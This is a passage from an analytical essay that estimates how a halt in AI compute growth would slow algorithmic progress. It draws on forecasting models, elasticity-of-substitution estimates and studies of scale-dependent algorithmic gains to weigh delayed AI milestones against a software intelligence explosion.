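Adaptation has the opposite effect. A person asked about losing nine-tenths of their chips may picture the difficult first months and overlook the smaller experiments and better tools they would eventually devise. If the reply is right that companies would learn to use fixed resources better, Jones's equation overstates how quickly the gains would fade, because it leaves out this adaptation.

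λ may also change as a halt goes on. If a laboratory's staff or its AI coding tools keep improving while its chips stay the same, chips become scarcer relative to everything else, and each additional researcher has less to work with. Compute would then matter more to research than it did when the surveys were done, and the later part of the fade would be steeper than the table above suggests. No laboratory at the frontier has gone through several years of frozen compute, so there is no direct measurement that would settle the matter.

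### The AI Futures Model with compute growth stopped

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed forecasting model, which gives some idea of how such a fade would affect milestones. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines, built the model. It is the successor to several earlier models, two of which, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, calculated software efficiency from research inputs with a growth equation of the same family as Jones's.

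The model's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. One of the model's developers ran it with growth in both experiment and training compute stopped at two different dates. The runs used the parameter settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters in the group.

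| Growth in compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as projected | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A halt in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, while a halt in 2029 delays it by only one. This is partly because less progress remains to be made by 2029, but that can't explain the whole difference. If progress had dropped at once to a fixed fraction of its old pace, both runs would have slowed by the same factor. Instead, measured from the date of the halt, the 2027 run takes about four times as long to reach the milestone as it would have without a halt, and the 2029 run takes less than twice as long (2.2 years instead of 1.2).

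A halt delays distant milestones more than near ones because it stops only the growth in compute. The laboratory keeps every chip it already has, so its researchers fall behind the old trend gradually, as the chips they would have bought fail to arrive. They reach a milestone one year away before the shortfall has become very large, but much of the work toward a milestone three years away takes place after algorithmic progress has slowed a great deal.

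The developer also reconstructed the result by hand, which makes the assumptions behind it easier to see. Experiment compute was growing about 3x a year and human labour about 2x. In the model, without transformative AI, these rates slow to about 2x and 1.5x by 2030. Multiplying experiment compute by 10 multiplies research effort by 2.5. Multiplying coding labour by 100 only about doubles research effort, but the developer rounded this up to a factor of three to allow for additional researchers as well as coders.

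With those numbers, growth in experiment compute raises research effort by 1.3x to 1.55x a year, and growth in labour raises it by 1.1x to 1.2x. If we take 1.4x and 1.15x as typical values, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, research effort therefore grows at 30% of its old rate, and the growth rate of software efficiency eventually falls to 30% of its old level too.

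The equation for g gives a timescale for "eventually". Research effort was growing at a logarithmic rate of about 0.48 a year and now grows at 0.14. After this slowdown, the rate of software progress takes about 3.9 years to halve. Over twelve years it averages just under half its old level, and it ends that period at 34% of that level, close to the floor. The developer's estimate of the average, made from a graph, was also about half.

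Training compute has also stopped growing, which slows progress by roughly another factor of two. Together, the two effects slow progress fourfold over the decade after the halt, in line with the full model's result for 2027.

The calculation also gives a rough check on Greenblatt's second estimate, in which hiring stops as well. With no growth in either input, the halving time is one divided by 0.48, or 2.1 years. At the faster growth rates that the developer gave for the time of writing, it is 1.7 years. These figures are at or slightly below the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and they don't allow for companies adapting. The 3.9-year figure is longer because it covers a different case, in which labour keeps growing.

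The hand calculation leaves out AI systems that do some of the research. In the full model, these systems reduce the effect of a compute halt at first, because more of the gains come from labour, which the halt doesn't stop. But coding labour needs experiments to work on, so no amount of extra coding labour in the model can raise research effort more than 15-fold if compute stays fixed. The developer thought these effects roughly cancelled out in the 2027 case.

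The dates in the table are less reliable than the pattern. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That is more than twice the shift produced by stopping compute growth in 2027. A parameter like this also changes the delay, because it changes how far away the milestone is when compute growth stops.

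Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026. On that forecast, a halt at the start of 2029 would come too late to delay the milestone. A halt at the start of 2027 would come about a year and a half before the milestone instead of three years, and the delay would probably be much closer to one year than to nine.

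### The sudden loss of training compute

All of these gradual declines are in algorithmic progress. A complete halt in compute growth would also remove about 53% of the growth in effective compute on the first day, at the working rates of 3.5x a year for training compute and 3x for algorithms. Even if Greenblatt's guess about the halving of algorithmic progress is exactly right, overall progress would more than halve immediately.

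A backlog is the most natural thing to fill that gap, so the first part of Greenblatt's argument matters a great deal. The next table gives the growth rate of effective compute after a complete halt, as a share of the rate before the halt. It assumes the rates above, experiment compute that had been growing 3x a year, and a λ of 0.4. The last column also assumes a backlog that lets training compute keep growing 3.5x a year for exactly two years without taking chips from experiments.

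| Time after the halt | No backlog | Two-year backlog |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 47% | 100% |
| 1 year | 32% | 86% |
| Just before 2 years | 25% | 78% |
| 3 years | 20% | 20% |

With the backlog, progress slows a little for two years and then drops steeply, much as Greenblatt describes. Without the backlog, progress is down to a quarter of its old pace by the time he expects anyone to see a clear difference.

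His prediction for 2031 or 2032 concerns a slowdown, which is less extreme than a halt. If budgets stop growing in 2029 but cheaper chips keep compute growing 1.4x a year, the pace of progress without a backlog falls immediately to 61% of its earlier rate, then to about 45% after two years and eventually to a little under 30%. More than half of the eventual loss is immediate. Slow diminishing returns in research therefore can't by themselves produce a two-year delay, so the prediction depends on larger runs being difficult to master or on observers being slow to notice the slowdown.

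The backlog would also have to be large. Two years of growth at 3.5x a year is a factor of 12, and three years is a factor of 43. A laboratory would need enough spare chips for a training run 12 to 43 times larger than its latest one, and something other than chips would have to be holding it back.

Greenblatt's figure of about 30 times the reinforcement learning compute of o3 falls within this range, since it equals 2.7 years of growth at 3.5x a year. But that figure describes May 2025, when laboratories were short of training tasks. Greenblatt expected them to produce more tasks quickly and use up the available compute "pretty soon". A backlog from 2025 is little help in 2029 unless new difficulties keep creating new backlogs. That could happen if each generation of larger runs brings its own infrastructure or data problems, as the reply assumes. It is less likely if the task shortage was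 a one-time effect of the move to reinforcement learning.

Laboratories have other, limited ways to reduce the initial effect of a slowdown. Nesov suggests in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* that they will train for longer once hardware and methods change more slowly, because they lose less by waiting. Doubling the length of a run from three and a half months to seven doubles its training compute, which is equal to between six and seven months of growth at the old rate. Laboratories can also keep buying data and training tasks. Greenblatt regards data and tasks bought on a large scale as more like compute than like algorithms, since a company can accumulate them by spending money. These purchases would help most if the slowdown came from a shortage of chips, because a budget cut by investors would also leave less money for data.

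Greenblatt could also reply that the 53% is too high. His own rate of 4.5x a year for algorithmic progress lowers the immediate loss from a complete halt to 45%, and the Epoch AI newsletter's 10x lowers it to 35%. He argued in 2025 that most of the previous two years' progress had come from algorithms, and that a system trained with the latest methods on only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. If training compute mattered that little, losing its growth would slow progress less.

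That reply works only if the algorithmic gains would have come without larger training runs, but MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most gains in pre-training efficiency to scale-dependent innovations. Some of what the calculations above count as algorithmic progress would then stop when training compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept making discoveries at the old rate. A λ of 0.4 would still describe how quickly the discoveries slow down, but overall progress would slow more on the first day than any of these percentages indicate.

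## The case that software progress continues without more compute

If AI systems could do the research, a laboratory would no longer have to hire people to make up for a shortage of chips. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI systems on the chips it already owns, so each improvement would increase the number of AI researchers working on the next one. A hardware slowdown might then have little effect on the pace of AI progress.

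### How progress could accelerate on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to illustrate how software progress could continue without more compute. AI systems do all the research at a laboratory whose stock of chips never changes. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

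Suppose instead that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

Eth and Davidson capture this with a parameter r, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last, but the workforce doing the research has also doubled, so growth is steady. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. In their simplest version, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 37% less time when r is 3. "Software" includes capability as well as efficiency. A capability improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

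The parameter comes from the same equation as the fade, with research effort in place of experiment compute. Suppose labour has a weight of α (alpha) in research effort and compute has the rest. When AI systems do all the research, labour grows in proportion to A. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of algorithms is then

g ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Better software raises the growth rate of software if r, the ratio αλ/β, is greater than 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses median values that correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2.

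### Where the estimates of r come from

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so the estimates rely on past progress by human researchers. The best data are on image recognition. Epoch AI compared growth in the number of authors publishing on computer vision and deep learning with the fall in the compute needed to train image recognition systems. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

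Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition data) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
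| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They then allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1.

The sizes of these adjustments are mostly guesses, and the result is close to the threshold. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had chosen 1.7 and changed nothing else, their median r would be 1.02.

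The two adjustments for fixed hardware bear directly on the disagreement with Whitfill and colleagues, who attribute algorithmic progress to compute in their model. The image recognition data come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing, but the estimate of 1.4 is calculated as if all the progress came from researchers. Davidson and Houlden correct for this by cutting r from 4 to 1.7, but someone who thought most of the progress came from chips would cut it further. Eth and Davidson made a similar correction a few months earlier, lowering their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

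Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite slightly higher, more recent central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors include Eth and Davidson as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not an independent check on the earlier work.

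Davidson and Houlden's simulation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, before the feedback loop has any effect. With compute held constant, the simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

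Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With every parameter at its median, r falls below 1 after about seven doublings of software, by which time the feedback loop has raised the pace by less than a fifth. An r below 1 wouldn't end rapid progress at once either. If r stayed at 0.7 after an eightfold jump, software progress would remain more than twice as fast as before automation for about a year. For the first year or so, the size of the jump therefore matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. (The jump may be smaller in practice, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.)

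### Whether labour can replace experiments

An eightfold jump requires millions of AI researchers to be useful without extra chips for their experiments. Sceptics doubt this. They argue that once researchers are using their chips as well as possible, additional researchers would mostly wait for results, and progress would slow because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a lab responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, its elasticity is 1. If it uses four times as much, its elasticity is 2. If it can't change the mix, its elasticity is 0.

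The next table shows how much research speeds up when a laboratory gets more labour but no more chips. It uses a standard economic formula in which labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 32x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 270x | no ceiling |

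If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

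One study tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. The baseline specification gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. The other specification assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which are comparable in size to the largest training runs and become more expensive as those runs grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

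These estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too limited to choose between them. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that spending on everything other than final training runs was about nine times spending on those runs.

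Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect the second specification is meant to measure. The −0.10 therefore reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

Even if the second specification is right, algorithmic progress need not slow in proportion to compute. In a complete halt, the largest training runs and the supply of chips for experiments would both stop growing, so a laboratory could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The specification counts against an explosion, but it also gives a reason to expect that losing compute growth would harm research less than Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes.

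Tom Davidson replies to this objection in a research note for Forethought. Sceptics often borrow an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, but automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, and Davidson expects smarter and faster researchers to run into bottlenecks less. Estimates of the elasticity are closer to 1 over longer periods, possibly because companies find new ways to use the inputs they have, and AI researchers might reorganise their work this way in days or weeks.

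An elasticity of 0.71 also implies that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. Davidson thinks any ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because such researchers could test ideas at smaller scale, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also work on tools and prompting, which need less compute. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling.

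His answer to the argument about near-frontier experiments is better supported. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This makes an elasticity of zero hard to defend. It is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute in general, because total compute was rising throughout.

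Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks the difference matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, although in the table it already changes the result threefold at 1,000 times the labour. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in under a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%.

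### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

Automated researchers would still need chips to run on, to test their ideas and to train their successors. A modified version of the AI Futures Model compares two scenarios in which compute stops growing at the same capability milestone, but the laboratory loses nine-tenths of its chips in one and keeps them all in the other. The loss makes the rest of the takeoff, the rapid progress that follows automation, an estimated six times slower at the median, with an 80% interval of about 3.5 to 8.

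The modification concerns when an algorithmic improvement starts to count. Several forecasting models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by today's software efficiency. If a laboratory doubles its efficiency, such a model also doubles the value of operations it performed years ago with older methods. In reality, a better training method does nothing for a model until someone spends compute training with it. The modified model therefore treats effective compute as a running total:

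effective compute added per year = training compute per year × current software efficiency

After a tenfold cut, the laboratory still has its best model, but the total grows at a tenth of its former speed. The rate then partly recovers, because better software makes each remaining operation worth more. How far it recovers depends on how much the cut slows research. The long-run result is

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

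Here λ measures how strongly research effort responds to compute. If ideas quickly get harder to find, β is large and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. If they hardly get harder to find, the slowdown approaches 10^λ, the effect of the cut on research alone, which is about 2.5 when λ is 0.4.

The AI Futures Model allows for both a takeoff on fixed hardware and a very fast takeoff. But software progress in the model still depends on compute, since losing nine-tenths of the chips lengthens takeoff from one year to about six. This result partly follows from the model's assumption that experiment compute is the main limit on research during takeoff. On the other hand, the model treats all training as one continuous run, so it understates how much a chip shortage would slow a laboratory that had to start again from scratch with a new architecture.

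The running total of compute also makes the slowdown after a halt more gradual. When compute stops growing, the laboratory can keep training at its latest rate, which still adds a great deal to the total each year. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, growth in effective compute would fall from 10.5x a year towards 3x, getting halfway in about four months. This adds only months to the delay, so it can't replace a two-year backlog.

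### Measurements from 2026

AI companies report that AI systems now do much more of their work than a year ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, working with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The research and development figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

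Both figures measure the share of the work that AI does. That share can rise quickly without research getting much faster, for example if AI takes over tasks that weren't slowing research down. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up research for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. It assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and research effort grows 3x a year, which implies that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage. Improving algorithms by about 15% raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point, so progress can sustain itself only if each additional point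 makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. They base this on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a figure the researchers consider very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

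The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10x a year, as the Epoch AI newsletter guesses, and research effort still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would meet it. The gain would probably fall short again once labour was counted as only part of research effort, because making researchers four times as productive doesn't give them four times as many chips for experiments.

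*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) finds that the same quantity matters most. His model separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, progress has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. Capability gains without efficiency gains spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

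Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, so the 49% applies only if experiments don't become the bottleneck. His result is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, because their finding concerns how strong the loop is now, while he asks where current trends lead as automation continues.

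### Automation before or after the hardware slowdown

Even without an intelligence explosion, a hardware slowdown could go unnoticed if software progress sped up enough to make up for the lost growth in training compute. At the working rates, a complete halt in compute growth would require algorithms to improve 10.5x a year instead of 3x, which is slightly more than twice as fast in orders of magnitude. That speedup is near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial jump.

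This view therefore replaces the proportional model and the two-to-three-year delay if AI systems can at least double the pace of algorithmic progress on existing chips and r stays at or above 1 afterwards. The improvements must also work without larger training runs, which rules out scale-dependent ones. If r is below 1, progress still slows, but from a faster pace, and a large enough initial speedup could hide the effect of the hardware slowdown for a year or more.

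AI systems have to automate AI research before compute growth slows. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Greenblatt expected compute growth to slow around 2029. If both dates are right, automation comes first, but the gap between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. If compute growth slows first, automation is delayed, as it was in the AI Futures Model runs with a halt in 2027.

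The date of a halt also determines how many chips the automated researchers have. If compute grows 3.5x a year, a halt at the start of 2027 leaves a laboratory with about a twelfth of the chips it would have had at the start of 2029. According to the estimate for a tenfold cut, a takeoff that would have taken one year with the 2029 stock would take six years or more with the 2027 stock. For most of that time, an outside observer might find it hard to distinguish the takeoff from the ordinary slowdown expected under the other two views.

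## How much algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute

Once compute stops growing, better software can sustain AI progress only if it works on training runs of the size laboratories already use. This holds whether people or AI systems do the research. Past algorithmic progress came while training runs were growing several-fold a year, so it is hard to tell how much of it would have happened without that growth.

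Algorithmic progress can depend on compute in two ways. First, researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If the stock of chips stops growing, this kind of research slows gradually.

Some improvements are also scale-dependent, saving proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Suppose a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^25 operations and a factor of three at 10^26. A laboratory that adopts it and then makes its training runs ten times larger gains an extra factor of 1.5 without a new idea. Such gains stop as soon as training runs stop growing, rather than tapering off.

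### What the estimates measure

The working rate of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss was falling. Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The 95% interval, which Ho later recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5x to 64x. Ho acknowledges in the Epoch AI newsletter that the statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argues that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

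Ho was also the lead author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures capability by benchmark scores instead of loss. It relates a model's capability score to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute when methods and data stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated it from 12 of Meta's Llama models, spanning three generations. The term b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the best models of their time, b rose by about 0.3 units a year. With an average k of 0.168, that increase has the same effect as multiplying training compute by six every year. Estimates of this yearly multiplier range from 1x to 50x.

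Much of this range comes from uncertainty about k, which matters less for predicting the effect of a halt than for measuring algorithmic progress. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives algorithmic progress of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20x. The second figure is higher because k is lower, but a lower k also means that extra compute adds less capability. Of the 0.55 units a year by which leading models improved, algorithms and data account for 0.26 (47%) with the Llama 2 k and 0.40 (73%) with the Llama 3.1 k. These percentages are the share of the improvement that would have happened with training compute fixed.

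The central estimate is that progress at fixed compute accounts for 0.3 of the 0.55 units, or 54%. Those 0.3 units are about the gap between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The remaining 0.25 units are what the formula gives for training compute growing 4.5x a year, a rate Epoch AI measured separately. With statistical error, the estimate for fixed-compute progress ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units. The formula also assumes that improvements work equally well at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

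### Catching up with old models is easier than building better ones

Much higher estimates measure a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a median reduction of 16x a year and a weighted average of nearly 60x. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

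This kind of catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Suppose a laboratory trains the best model in the world with 10^26 operations, and a year later a smaller company matches it with 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the compute. Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, and training on answers written by the first model cut it by almost another factor of seven. The leading laboratory can also use the better methods, but it has no stronger model to learn from, so its next run of 10^26 operations is equivalent to only three times as much compute with the old methods, rather than 20 times.

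Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. According to Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the training compute.

Catch-up rates also overstate progress when the first model to reach a given level was trained inefficiently. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a more than 200-million-fold improvement in efficiency. Some newer models also match older ones partly by reasoning for longer when people use them, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

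We therefore can't infer much from Scher's estimate about the first year after a halt. Companies could keep reducing the cost of matching the last frontier models for some time, even if the frontier had almost stopped advancing.

### The ablation and scaling experiments

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

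Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, they made small models 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, which brought the total to a factor of about 76 and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

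They looked for the rest in scale. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with 2017-style components at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of compute:

removable loss ∝ (training compute)^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate, so the newer components reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale the experiments covered. The LSTM improves more slowly, and needs about 24 times its original compute to match the gain the modern Transformer gets from a tenfold increase. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4x with no change to its algorithm. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x.

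The Chinchilla correction of 2022 is another gain that depends on scale. Developers had followed a rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more training text. Correcting the rule made little difference in small training runs and more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move to the Transformer yields a 352x gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a combined gain of about 3,360x. Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. The combined gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's.

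The total is uncertain, partly because the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, and one way of doing the calculation gives a far wider range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly any time learning to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than these did. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

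Algorithmic progress may depend on scale even more than the MIT results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, and in both studies the gain grew with training compute.

### Why a measured rate can mislead

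The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm researchers use as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year and changes nothing else. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they don't improve when compared with ordinary Transformers because they are always twice as good.

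If the developer's training compute grows 4.1x a year, the comparison with LSTMs attributes about a quarter of its progress to algorithms. But all of its progress, including that quarter, would stop if compute stopped growing, because the improvement came entirely from larger training runs.

Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 at the scales developers actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have improved 155x, about half as much in orders of magnitude. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer, so even half the old rate might be hard to sustain without another invention of that importance.

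It is less clear that the same half applies to current progress. Even without recent advances, no laboratory would be using LSTMs, and the slope that Ho and colleagues took from the Llama models already includes the benefit of scaling a Transformer. The effect of a future halt depends on how strongly the newest improvements rely on scale, which nobody has measured well.

Forethought also gives a reason why progress might be faster after a halt. Each new scale of training may make new improvements possible, which researchers explore only gradually. If compute stopped growing at 10^27 operations, laboratories would have had little time to look for what works at that scale. The first year after the halt might then be unusually productive, although past rates of progress can't be used to estimate by how much.

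### Advances that need large compute

Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted known algorithmic advances by whether they help at small scale. Josephson writes in an account for Epoch AI that they reviewed several families of language models and tested some of the techniques on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Combining three techniques that help at any scale made training 3.5 times as efficient. Advances that need large compute, mainly the Transformer and designs derived from it, have delivered efficiency gains of 10x to 50x or more. Josephson guesses that these advances account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains.

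One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models that weren't short of memory, so it didn't look very useful. As models grew, memory became a serious constraint, and several large models adopted the technique.

The 99% is a rough guess that depends heavily on one invention. An improvement that needs a lot of compute also doesn't necessarily need growing compute. After a halt, a laboratory that can train with 10^26 operations can still discover and use an improvement that works only at 10^26, but not one that needs 10^27. Josephson points out that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which is probably enough to reveal many scale-dependent ideas. His results therefore suggest that a halt would hurt a leading laboratory much less than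 a small one, at least in the first year.

### What loss leaves out

Based on the MIT experiments, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, have gained less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the other components Gundlach and colleagues looked at, and 2x for techniques they left out. He counts better data, longer contexts, hardware-specific engineering and reinforcement learning separately. Byrnes cautions that he has never trained a language model.

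Byrnes checks these numbers against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. The split is a guess, but it gives data a larger role than learning algorithms.

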